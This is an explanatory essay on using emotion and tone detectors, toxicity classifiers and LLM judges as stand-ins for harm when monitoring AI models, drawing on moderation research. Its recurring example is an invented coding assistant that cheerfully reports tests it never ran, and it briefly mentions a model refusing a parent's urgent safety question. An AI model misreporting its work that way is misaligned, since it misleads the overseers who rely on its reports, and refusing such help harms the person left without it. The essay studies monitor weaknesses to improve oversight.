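# Affect detectors as stand-ins for harm in AI oversight

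## What do affect detectors measure, and what counts as harm?

An affect detector is a program that scores the emotional tone of text. The simplest ones count cheerful and gloomy words. Others estimate how polite, frustrated or hostile a message would seem to a reader. Businesses use them to sort product reviews, and website moderators use them to find abusive comments. AI developers have begun to use them for oversight, which means noticing when a language model behaves badly.

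"Affect" is psychologists' general term for emotion and mood. Applied to text, it means emotional tone, whether or not anyone feels the emotion. A cheerful form letter has positive affect even if nobody who worked on it was cheerful.

Tone is easy to measure because a program needs only the text and a fraction of a second. Finding out whether a model did damage can mean going through logs, checking facts and asking what the user wanted. So people measure tone as a proxy for harm. This works only as far as the two are connected, and a model can do damage in a pleasant tone or sound hostile without doing any.

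### Tone and conduct

In one invented exchange, a programmer asks a coding assistant to run the tests before a software release. The assistant never runs them but replies, "Happy to help! All the tests passed, thanks for your patience." In another, a man asks a chatbot to help him secretly track his former girlfriend through her phone. The chatbot replies, "I'm upset by this request and I refuse. Tracking her phone is illegal and could harm her."

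A simple tone score wrongly ranks the lie about the tests above the refusal. *A new ANEW* (Nielsen, 2011) introduced a list of English words, now usually called AFINN, that scores each word from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). By the values in the copy in the Apache Software Foundation's code repository, the lie gets 3 points for "happy", 2 for "help" and 2 for "thanks", a total of 7. The refusal loses 2 points each for "upset", "refuse" and "harm" and 3 for "illegal", a total of −9. Dividing by the number of words, as Nielsen did, gives 0.64 and −0.53, which keeps the same order. A developer who treated low scores as a sign of harm would investigate the refusal and ship the untested software.

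Harm here means damage that a model's words or actions cause or make likely, including damage through deception and unauthorised acts. The lie about the tests counts even if the software works, because it makes a faulty release more likely. A better word list would not have caught the lie, because an assistant that really had run the tests could have sent an identical reply. Any detector that sees only the reply must give the honest and dishonest versions the same score, and telling them apart requires checking the test log.

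Tone is sometimes part of the harm, though. A chatbot that verbally abuses a lonely teenager does harm through its tone, so a hostility detector comes close to measuring the harm itself. Refusals can also be harmful, even when they sound apologetic, such as when a model declines to tell a parent what to do about a swallowed battery.

Crossing tone with conduct gives four combinations.

| | Harmful conduct | Harmless conduct |
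|---|---|---|
| **Calm or pleasant tone** | The assistant warmly reports tests it never ran. A tone alarm misses it. | The assistant gives a correct answer in plain prose. A tone alarm rightly stays off. |
| **Upset or hostile tone** | The assistant insults the user and deletes the user's files. A tone alarm catches it. | The chatbot refuses, in distressed words, to help a stalker. A tone alarm goes off for nothing. |

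All four combinations of tone and harm are easy to imagine, but a tone alarm's usefulness depends on how many real replies fall into each. If most harmful replies are also upset or hostile, the alarm will catch most of the harm. If most upset or hostile replies are harmful, reviewers will waste little time on false alarms. Neither condition implies the other, so both have to be measured.

### Whose emotion, and where

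Psychologists commonly describe affect along a few scales. Valence is how positive or negative an emotion is, and arousal is how intense it is. *VAD-Net* (2025), a study of facial expressions, gave its annotators excitement and fear as examples of high arousal and calm as an example of low arousal. Many researchers add dominance, the sense of being in control. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) connects these scales to 1957 work by Osgood and colleagues. They had people rate words on scales between opposites, and a few dimensions accounted for much of the variation in the ratings.

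Fury and delight are close in arousal but far apart in valence. Fury and gloom differ widely in arousal but have similar valence, so a detector that outputs only valence cannot tell an angry message from a sad one. AFINN is one such detector. Nielsen scored its words for valence alone, "for ease of labeling", and left out words like "surprise", which is high in arousal but can be good or bad.

Valence and arousal also overlap in practice. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) reports that in a widely used word list from the National Research Council of Canada, very positive and very negative words both tend to be high in arousal, while calm words tend to fall near the middle of the valence scale. A deception written in businesslike prose would also fall near the middle, where word scores are least informative. The list has grown to about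 55,000 terms in its 2025 version, according to Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*, but adding vocabulary may not help much with this problem.

Such numbers mostly reflect how readers react to words, not how the writer feels. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reprints the instructions from a standard word-rating study by Warriner and colleagues, which asked people to rate "how you felt while reading each word". A detector then applies these ratings of words on their own to a sentence by somebody else.

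Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, separates several targets that people confuse. Given a tweet by Sara, one might want to know what Sara feels, what a reader thinks she feels, what she is trying to convey, what the tweet makes a reader feel, or how emotional its language is, regardless of whose emotions are involved. Mohammad observes that many systems measure only the last of these, even when their makers state a different goal. He also says that machines can never infer a person's true emotional state, though they can infer some small and useful part of it.

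There is some evidence on how large the gap is. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions plus "neutral". Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models did better than the other people on most emotions. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better still, but some of what the writers had in mind was probably never in the post.

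The problem is worse with a language model, because there is no author whose own label could settle the matter. The safe term is "apparent affect", meaning the emotion that a model's words or conduct would suggest in a person, without claiming that the model feels it. The chatbot in the second exchange has the apparent affect of someone upset, which describes only its wording.

To use affect detectors for oversight, a developer has to decide whose affect to score. The user's affect is indirect evidence about the model. People get annoyed when an assistant fails them, but only if they notice, so the programmer who wrongly believes the tests passed will be happy. The model's apparent affect is closer to its conduct in time and place, but the two exchanges show that this doesn't guarantee that the affect reflects the conduct.

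The developer also has to decide where to apply the detector. It can be run on messages or on the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, which can differ in tone from the reply. The developer can also measure internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes words, in which researchers have found directions associated with particular emotion concepts. Frustration in a user's message, frustrated wording in a model's reasoning and an activation pattern associated with frustration are separate measurements, so evidence that one tracks harm does not show that the others do.

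### Word lists and patterns

A word-list detector looks up a value for each word, adds the values and may divide by the length of the text. Pattern matching applies the same idea using phrases, or rules that cover variant spellings. For example, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code uses a pattern to spot swearing and complaints in users' messages.

Adding up the values of individual words works better than one might expect. Nielsen tested the AFINN word list on 1,000 tweets, each rated for sentiment by ten people, and found a correlation of 0.56 with the average rating, although only 422 of the 4,095 different words in the tweets were on the list. The correlation stayed between 0.54 and 0.58 whichever way Nielsen combined the values.

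But the list is one person's judgement, and some of its entries are strange. In the Apache copy, "ominous" scores +3 and "irresponsible" and "exasperated" both score +2, so a user who writes "I am exasperated" makes the conversation look happier.

To avoid relying on one person's judgment, Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, had ten people rate each of more than 9,000 candidate words, emoticons and abbreviations from −4 to +4. They kept about 7,500 whose ratings did not vary too widely. "Okay" averaged 0.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The program stores how much the raters disagreed about each word but, according to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, uses only the average.

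VADER then adjusts the values by rule. The version in NLTK, a popular Python toolkit for language processing, is open to inspection, and Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, set out the steps:

1. Look up the value of each word.
2. Strengthen it by 0.293 if a word like "very" comes just before, or weaken it by the same amount for a word like "slightly". The effect fades a little with distance.
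3. Strengthen it by 0.733 if the word is in capitals and the rest of the text is not.
4. Multiply by −0.74 if a negation such as "not" appears among the three preceding words.
5. If the sentence contains "but", halve the values before it and multiply those after it by 1.5.
6. Add everything up to get a sum *s*, with a bonus for exclamation marks, and convert it to a score between −1 and +1 with the formula *s* / √(*s*² + 15).

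Hutto and Gilbert report that the sentiment scores VADER gives tweets have a correlation of 0.88 with the average ratings of twenty people, about the same as a single human rater achieves. Those people rated only the sentiment of each tweet, not whether it was true or did any damage.

To turn the score into a decision, the user picks a threshold. VADER's *About the Scoring* lists 0.5 and −0.5 as typical thresholds for positive and negative. With these, a sentence whose only scored word is "good" scores 0.44, which counts as neutral. The thresholds are a convention in the field, and anyone using the score as an alarm would have to choose their own.

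### Classifiers, and how politeness became a number

A classifier learns its word values from examples instead of taking them from a list. People label a set of texts, and a training procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the labels. In the common form called logistic regression, the program describes each text by features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on (say, whether "please" occurs), multiplies each by its weight, and adds a constant:

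*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

It then squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

When *z* is 0, *p* is 0.5; it approaches 1 as *z* increases and 0 as *z* decreases. One can read *p* as the estimated probability that a human would apply the label. Modern classifiers use features learned by a neural network instead of hand-picked ones, but many still end with this step and a threshold.

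An affect detector's measurements depend on its labels, and the Stanford politeness corpus documents its labeling in unusual detail. *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) describes how nearly 11,000 requests from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were rated for politeness. Each request was two sentences long and ended in a question mark. Five people rated each one by imagining that a co-worker had emailed it to them and moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Because some people use the whole slider and others stay near the middle, the researchers rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread. A request's politeness score is the mean of its five rescaled ratings.

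The raters often disagreed, which the average doesn't show. Among the least polite quarter of Wikipedia requests, all five raters put the slider on the same side of the middle 62% of the time, and among the most polite quarter 51%. In the two middle quarters they did so 8% and 3% of the time. The researchers therefore trained their classifier only on the top and bottom quarters, which they called "polite" and "impolite". *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) reused the corpus with the same cut. A classifier trained this way will still produce a score for a middling request, even though its training data included none.

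The corpus also reveals which phrases carry the score. These are the average ratings of Wikipedia requests with various features, where a random request would get 0:

| Feature | Example | Average politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | +0.87 |
| "By the way" | "By the way, where did you find…" | +0.63 |
| "Please" in mid-sentence | "Could you please say more…" | +0.49 |
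| Apology | "Sorry to bother you…" | +0.36 |
| Positive words | "This is a great way to deal…" | +0.12 |
| Negative words | "If you're going to accuse me…" | −0.13 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings…" | −0.30 |
| Appeal to fact | "In fact you did link…" | −0.38 |
| Blunt opening | "So can you retrieve it or not?" | −0.43 |

"Please" counts as polite in the middle of a sentence but rude at the start, where it usually introduces an order. Happy and unhappy words barely affect the score. Appeals to fact count as rude, which should worry anyone who wants to use politeness as a sign of good behaviour, because flatly telling people they are mistaken sounds just as rude when the correction is right.

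This fits one family of models of politeness, which *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) reviews. In these models, a speaker trades off being accurate against making the listener feel good, and also wants to seem both kind and honest. On this account, some speech is polite because the speaker gave up some accuracy.

The resulting classifier was right about 84% of the time on Wikipedia requests, compared with 87% for a fresh set of human raters and 50% for guessing. When it was trained on Wikipedia and tested on Stack Exchange, its accuracy fell to 68%, while human raters got 81%. Both sites are communities of people making requests in English, so this is a small change of setting compared with a move to, say, the output of a coding agent. To score new requests, the researchers put the classifier's output through a logistic function, as above, which gives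 every request a number between 0 and 1 however far it is from the training material.

One study of politeness scores found that Wikipedia editors who won election as administrators had been more polite than other editors beforehand, and became less polite once elected. A politeness score can evidently change with a person's status, without any change in whether they are being honest.

### Language models as judges

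An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade a text. The developer writes a rubric, a program adds the text, and the judge replies with a number or label, which the program extracts. This requires no training, and the developer can change what the judge grades for by rewriting a paragraph of the rubric.

A good rubric ties numbers to descriptions. *Evaluating Human-LLM Representation Alignment* (2025), a study of communication aids, included a valence scale in its prompts, where −5 means something like extreme anger, −2.5 mild annoyance, 0 indifference, 2.5 mild pleasure and 5 intense joy. It also included matching scales for arousal and dominance. The study used the valence scale to generate sentences, but it would also work for grading. A rubric for oversight should also state whose affect to score and how to treat quoted text.

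Judges can take account of context, which word lists cannot, but tone can still mislead them. Sharma, Jain and colleagues (WASSA, *15th Workshop on Computational Approaches to Subjectivity, Sentiment and Social Media Analysis*, 2026) report on language models asked to find propaganda in news articles and social media posts. The models found most of it but also flagged a lot that was not propaganda, and they were especially sensitive to loaded language and name-calling. A judge's assessment of harm may therefore partly reflect tone.

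Still, being able to ask about harm directly weakens the case for measuring tone. A word list can only measure tone, but asking a judge about conduct is roughly as easy as asking it about mood. The main obstacle is then that the judge may lack the evidence. To catch the coding assistant's lie, for example, it would need the test log.

### One sentence, three scores

If a user writes, "Your summary is great," only "great" is in VADER's lexicon. It has a value of 3.1, so the formula gives the sentence a score of 3.1 / √(3.1² + 15), or 0.62.

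Suppose the classifier has a constant of −0.2, a weight of 1.7 for "great", and a weight of zero for the other words. Then *z* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.82, so the program labels the message positive if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9.

A judge using the rubric above should answer about 2.5. The table gives the same calculation for three variations. Its last column lists the answers that follow from the rubric, but a real model might answer differently.

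| Message | VADER | Invented classifier | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your summary is great. | 0.62 | 0.82 | about 2.5 |
| Your summary is not great. | −0.51 | 0.67, or 0.18 with word pairs | about −2.5 |
| Your summary is great. (Sarcastic: it left out half the document.) | 0.62 | 0.82 | negative, given the context |
| The client wrote "great summary" in the margin. | 0.62 | 0.82 | about 0 for the user's own tone |

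Negation is the easy case, and VADER gets the sign right by multiplying 3.1 by −0.74. In VADER's *Python Code Example*, a sentence calling the program smart, handsome and funny scores 0.83, and inserting "not" and "nor" reduces its positive share to zero. AFINN made no adjustment for negation in Nielsen's test. The invented classifier fails if it uses only single words, because a weight of −0.8 for "not" is too small to cancel "great". It gets the sign right if it also has a feature for the pair "not great", with a weight of −2.2.

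Neither method can reliably detect sarcasm from a message alone, because a sincere message can use the same words. VADER's code includes a few fixed idioms, such as "yeah right" with a score of −2, but nobody can list every sarcastic phrase in advance. The judge might recognize sarcasm, but only if the developer includes the earlier part of the conversation.

VADER doesn't distinguish between speakers, so it counts the client's praise as the user's. But if the quotation had been only the word "great", the NLTK version would have scored the message 0, because its code removes a punctuation mark from one end of a word but not from both, and then fails to find the word in its list. A one-word insult in quotation marks can be missed in the same way, although an insult in a longer quotation counts in full. This matters for oversight because assistants often quote from the documents they summarise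 and the complaints they answer.

### Sentiment, politeness, frustration and toxicity

These four are separate quantities, though people often treat them as one and call it "negativity". A detector for one is a poor detector for the rest.

Sentiment, in its usual technical sense, is an attitude towards a target, such as a product. Politeness concerns the respect a speaker shows the other person. Frustration is the state of someone who is trying to get something and can't. A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of the chance that readers would find a text rude, hostile or likely to drive people from a discussion. Moderators have long used such scores, with mixed results.

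A user might write, "Sorry to bother you, but this is the third time the same command has failed." AFINN scores this message −5, based on "sorry", "bother" and "failed". The politeness raters would probably have rated it polite, since requests with apologies averaged +0.36. The writer is plainly frustrated, but nobody would call the message toxic. AFINN gives a score of +4 to the taunt "Haha, love watching you people fail."

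Hernandez Caralt, Sekulic and colleagues (2025), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, tested ways to detect frustration among users of a deployed customer-service-style system that helps people complete tasks through conversation. They compared the system's existing keyword method, open-source sentiment tools, methods for detecting when a dialogue has broken down, and a prompted language model. The open-source tools showed clear limitations on real conversations. The language model did best, with a 16% relative improvement in F1, a score that both missed cases and false alarms lower. Detecting frustration therefore needed a dedicated method, even though frustration sounds like a plain case of negative sentiment.

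### How to tell whether a detector works

Suppose a developer uses a tone score to flag conversations for review. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the detector flags. Lowering the score threshold flags more harmful and harmless conversations, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

Li and colleagues tested language models against authors' own emotion labels. Averaged over all the emotions, the models had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.50. So roughly six in ten of the labels they attached did not match the author's, and the models missed half of the labels the author had chosen. Human raters of the same age group, gender and race as the author had the same precision and a recall of only 0.29. Using emotion as a proxy for harm adds a second source of error to these errors in detecting emotion.

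Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all conversations that are harmful. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, a detector that flags 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the rest will flag 80 harmful conversations and 990 harmless ones. Its precision is about 7%, so more than nine in ten of the flagged conversations that reviewers read will be harmless. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 47%. Test sets often contain a much higher share of harmful conversations than ordinary use does, so precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

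AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks cases, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that reversing the scores would improve the ranking. With negative tone as the alarm, the AUROC for the two exchanges about the tests and the phone is 0. Two exchanges are too few to establish how well a detector works in general, but they show that it can do worse than chance on a particular kind of case.

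Because AUROC compares harmful cases with harmless ones directly, it stays the same when the base rate changes. If only 10 of the 10,000 conversations were harmful, the detector in the example would keep its AUROC, but its precision would drop below 1%. All of these measures also assume that someone has labeled the harmful conversations without relying on tone. If the people or judges doing the labeling mark down rude replies and let courteous ones pass, a tone detector's results will match their labels, and it will seem better at detecting harm than it is.

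## What did content moderation learn from scoring tone?

Website moderators had to deal with the difference between tone and harm years before AI developers did. The best-documented case is Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. A website sent it a comment and got back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, plus scores for insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and identifies 241 research papers that used or studied it. Its mistakes are therefore unusually well known, though its less open competitors may have made just as many.

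### What Perspective measured

Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". Its instructions for raters were looser. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a rater could call a comment toxic if either it was rude or it might drive people away. Neither version mentions whether the comment is accurate or hurt anyone.

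Even the link between rudeness and people leaving a site is doubtful. In a 2025 experiment that the same review describes, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed toxic posts from people's social media feeds, and those people then spent less time on the sites. This suggests that toxic posts keep some readers on the sites longer.

Perspective scored each comment without seeing the surrounding conversation or knowing who was speaking to whom. It ignored everything after the first 501 characters. Jigsaw also scaled the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, a far higher share than in most real forums. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that collection, it would mean only about a 17% chance in a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, even if toxic comments looked the same in both places and so did harmless ones.

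Publishers including the New York Times and Vox Media built Perspective into their comment systems. A plugin for the forum software Discourse showed one notice to a user who tried to submit a toxic post and another to the moderators.

AI developers also used the scores to evaluate language models and filter their training text. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by use, 61 used Perspective for evaluation and 29 used it for filtering. Perspective supplied the scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing how often a model continues with something toxic, and for the toxicity part of HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks. A developer who uses the same classifier to filter the training text and grade the finished model cannot discover the classifier's mistakes, because they affect both steps in the same way.

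The scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the classifier, and it did not number the versions. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of the 37 models in HELM's toxicity benchmark changed, even though the prompts and models were the same.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as the last day of service. Jigsaw cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying the tool.

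### False alarms about dialect and teasing

Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. In African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, the second sentence means the same as the first and isn't rude. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and investigates how widespread such errors were and where they came from.

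The researchers took two collections of tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000, already labelled by paid online raters for offensive or abusive language. They used an existing model to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary whether it was in African American English or the English more typical of white Americans. They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on the two groups of tweets.

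| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: wrongly classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: wrongly classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: abusive, hateful or spam, but classed as none of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The last row shows that the classifier also let through far more of the bad tweets in white-aligned English, so moving the threshold could not have fixed the problem for both groups.

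Much of the bias was already in the labels. Sap and colleagues had new raters judge whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Some raters saw only the text, while others also saw the tweet's likely dialect or were prompted to think about the author's likely race. Answers were scored from 0 for "no" to 1 for "yes". Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 when raters saw only the text and 0.44 with either addition. Some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figure isn't necessarily the right one. But the wording was the same in every condition, so a label based on wording alone leaves out something raters consider relevant.

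Drag performers have a similar problem. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, draw on linguists' work on "mock impoliteness", in which LGBTQ people trade insults to cope with hostility. They ran Perspective on more than 114,000 tweets from 80 drag performers, several white nationalists and other public figures. According to a 2019 summary by InternetLab, the Brazilian research centre where they did the work, average toxicity scores ranged from 16.68% to 37.81% for the performers and from 21.30% to 28.87% for the white nationalists. Some performers scored higher than every white nationalist in the comparison.

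These are average scores for whole accounts, so they don't show how many harmless tweets a moderator would have removed. Some of the performers' tweets may have been hostile. Still, in many of these cases the classifier seems to have got both the tone and the harm wrong. A teasing insult between friends is friendly, and a detector that measured affect well would score it as friendly. Perspective couldn't do this reliably because it had no information about who the friends were.

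### Hate without rude words

Measuring tone more accurately would not help detect a hateful sentence written calmly. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) collected such sentences in *ToxiGen*. They showed GPT-3, an early large language model, examples of toxic or harmless statements about a minority group and had it write more of the same kind. It produced 274,186 statements about 13 groups, about half of them toxic. Around 98% of the statements contain no swearing or slurs.

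Existing classifiers rated as neutral a hateful statement that described the members of a group as "bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else". They flagged the harmless sentence "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong". The hateful statement contains some praise, so its sentiment score could easily be positive.

People then rated 792 of the statements, and the researchers tested two existing classifiers against those ratings. Both had an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. The statements were a harder test than ordinary posts because the researchers had generated some of them to fool a classifier. But the same classifiers scored only 0.47 to 0.65 on three collections of posts written by humans.

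Extra training on ToxiGen raised the AUROC to 0.93 or more on ToxiGen's own statements, and to between 0.54 and 0.71 on the human posts. Classifiers can evidently learn to recognise some hate without rude words, but most of the improvement was on text that resembled the new training examples.

This weakness also affects the evaluation of language models. *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) trained one copy of the open model Pythia on posts from r/Incels and another on posts from r/ForeverAlone. Both were Reddit forums where men discussed loneliness, but earlier studies had found r/Incels, which Reddit banned in 2017, to be much more misogynistic. If toxicity scores measure this kind of harm, they should be higher for the r/Incels copy.

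The researchers gave the models openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on data from Jigsaw. They had wanted to use Perspective but couldn't get a large enough quota. The result depended on how they summarised the scores. The r/Incels copy looked better than the original Pythia, which had no extra training on either forum, when they took the highest toxicity score among each prompt's continuations. It looked worse than both other models when they counted the continuations that scored above a threshold.

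A plain word list did better. Specialists in online misogyny had compiled it, and the researchers counted the continuations that contained at least one of its terms. As expected, the r/Incels copy scored as more misogynistic than the r/ForeverAlone copy. The list targeted the harm that the researchers wanted to measure, although word lists are usually cruder than trained classifiers. The results are preliminary and rest on the assumption that each copy picked up its forum's attitudes, which the researchers had not yet checked by reading the outputs systematically.

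### What the classifiers respond to

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show why a classifier makes mistakes. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed a test, *HateCheck*, that gives a better idea of the reasons. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate and asked what moderation software gets wrong. They used these interviews and earlier research to write 18 kinds of hateful message and 11 kinds of harmless message that use similar words. They made each harmless message by changing a hateful one as little as possible. At least four out of five trained annotators agreed with the intended label for every message in the final set of 3,728.

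They tested Perspective in December 2020, applying a 50% threshold to its "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech than its toxicity score. The table gives its accuracy on some of these categories, with an example or description of each.

| Hateful | Correct | Harmless | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]." | 98.6% | "I love [group]." | 54.0% |
| "[Group] are scum." | 98.6% | A post that quotes such a statement and calls it hurtful | 15.6% |
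| "[Group] lives do not matter." | 96.4% | "No [group] deserves to die." | 3.8% |
| A slur used as an insult | 66.0% | A slur that members of the group have reclaimed | 28.4% |
| Hate with swearing | 100% | Swearing about something else | 98.0% |

Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful messages but was right about only 48.2% of the harmless ones. Testing it only on hateful messages would have made it look excellent. The contrasts suggest that it relied heavily on a group's name combined with words like "die" or "scum", and largely ignored the rest of the sentence. The last row shows that it did not simply count swear words.

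SiftNinja, another commercial product in the test, showed the opposite pattern. It was right about 86.6% of the harmless messages, but only because it flagged almost nothing, and it caught just 9% of the hateful ones. Judging a classifier therefore requires both columns. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good result only rules out a particular weakness. A classifier could pass every test in HateCheck and still fail on hate that takes some other form.

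### Sentiment and regard

Researchers who study bias in language models had been using sentiment scores as a proxy too. They consider a model biased if its text systematically makes readers think less of one group than of another. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) had two early language models complete phrases like "The woman worked as" and "The Black man worked as". They then replaced the mention of the group with "XYZ". Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral.

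Sheng and colleagues therefore introduced regard, a separate measure of how positively or negatively a text makes people perceive the group it describes. In their example "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", the sentiment is positive but the regard for XYZ is negative. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but positive regard.

Three people rated each of 360 completions for both sentiment and regard, and the 302 with a clear majority label were kept. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.95 for completions of phrases like "XYZ was known for" and 0.70 for completions about jobs. Descriptions of character use words like "kind" that affect both ratings, while the name of a job can carry a lot of social meaning in neutral words.

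These correlations are between human ratings. When scores from VADER, the word-list program described earlier, replaced the human sentiment ratings, the correlations with regard fell to 0.69 and 0.54, because VADER's mistakes about sentiment added to the difference between sentiment and regard. A developer who had checked only the first kind of phrase would have trusted sentiment too much as a proxy for bias.

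The researchers also trained a classifier to predict regard directly. It was right on nearly 80% of a test set of only 30 examples. It generally showed larger gaps in negative scores between groups than VADER did, which suggests that studies relying on sentiment had underestimated the bias.

### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook had an affect signal that did carry information about harm. It came from readers clicking an angry face under a post. The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses internal documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen to reconstruct what the company did with this signal.

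Starting in 2017, Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes when ranking posts in people's feeds, because it reasoned that a reaction showed more interest than a like. In effect, it treated anger as a sign that people wanted more such posts, and posts that made people angry spread further.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts containing misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving these reactions less weight, but the proposals stalled. Later research found that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to one and a half likes, and that September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content,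 and were as active as before.

The angry reaction had an advantage over Perspective's scores, because the people who clicked it could consider what a post meant and who had written it. But "much more frequent" compares kinds of post and doesn't measure the signal's precision. People also click the angry face under accurate reports of injustice, and if most angry reactions went to posts like that, deleting every post that drew them would have been a bad policy. Facebook's final, much milder step was to stop rewarding anger. That can be worthwhile even if the signal is wrong about many individual posts.

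### Classifiers for named harms

Newer moderation classifiers sort text into named kinds of harm instead of giving it a single toxicity score. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, including violent crimes, defamation and hate. OpenAI's moderation service has 13, including hate, harassment, violence, self-harm and sexual content, which *LionGuard 2* (2025) lists. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety also assigns each case a severity level, according to *ExpGuard* (2026).

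Some of these classifiers are language models that take the definition of a harm as part of their input. With Google's ShieldGemma, a developer supplies a policy in ordinary words along with the text. The prompt includes a question about whether the text breaks the policy, and the program computes a score from the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No". The developer can change the definition without retraining the model.

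This is a better target than rudeness, because a leaked home address has no characteristic tone. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that guardrails of this kind catch problems with privacy, intellectual property and politics that older filters for training data miss. But some categories are still partly about tone. OpenAI defines harassment in terms of "harassing language towards any target", and the equivalent category in LionGuard 2 is "insults". OpenAI's 13 categories also don't cover the coding assistant's cheerful lie about the software tests.

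A classifier with a category for hate may also fail to apply it as written. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general language models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed. Llama Guard 3's written policy defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which a friendly use of a reclaimed slur does not do, but it still flagged many such posts as hate. WildGuard, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged all of them.

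Across all eight systems, agreement with the community's judgments ranged from −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30. OpenAI's service gave elevated hate and harassment scores to many friendly posts, and hate scores close to zero to many derogatory posts that contained one of the slurs.

This comparison is partly unfair to the classifiers. The annotators judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, which the text alone often doesn't reveal, though real moderation systems often lack that information too. WildGuard was designed for conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. The models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

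When Chance and Chang rewrote ShieldGemma's policy to state that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its violation scores fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, by an average of 0.06 and 0.13 respectively. They conclude that the model had become more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart.

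*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* also finds that current guardrails' decisions correlate with those of a simple list of blocked words. This could mean that the guardrails rely on such words, or only that harmful text often contains them. Separating these explanations would require comparing polite and rude versions of the same harmful content, which neither audit did. Their results are better evidence of sensitivity to particular words than to tone in general.

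Harsh exaggeration is also still difficult to classify. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) includes a post about a government body that ends with "Kill it with fire!" Google's Gemma 4 classed it as safe, on the grounds that it was hyperbole about an institution, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 classed it as a threat.

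## What does a frustrated user reveal about the model?

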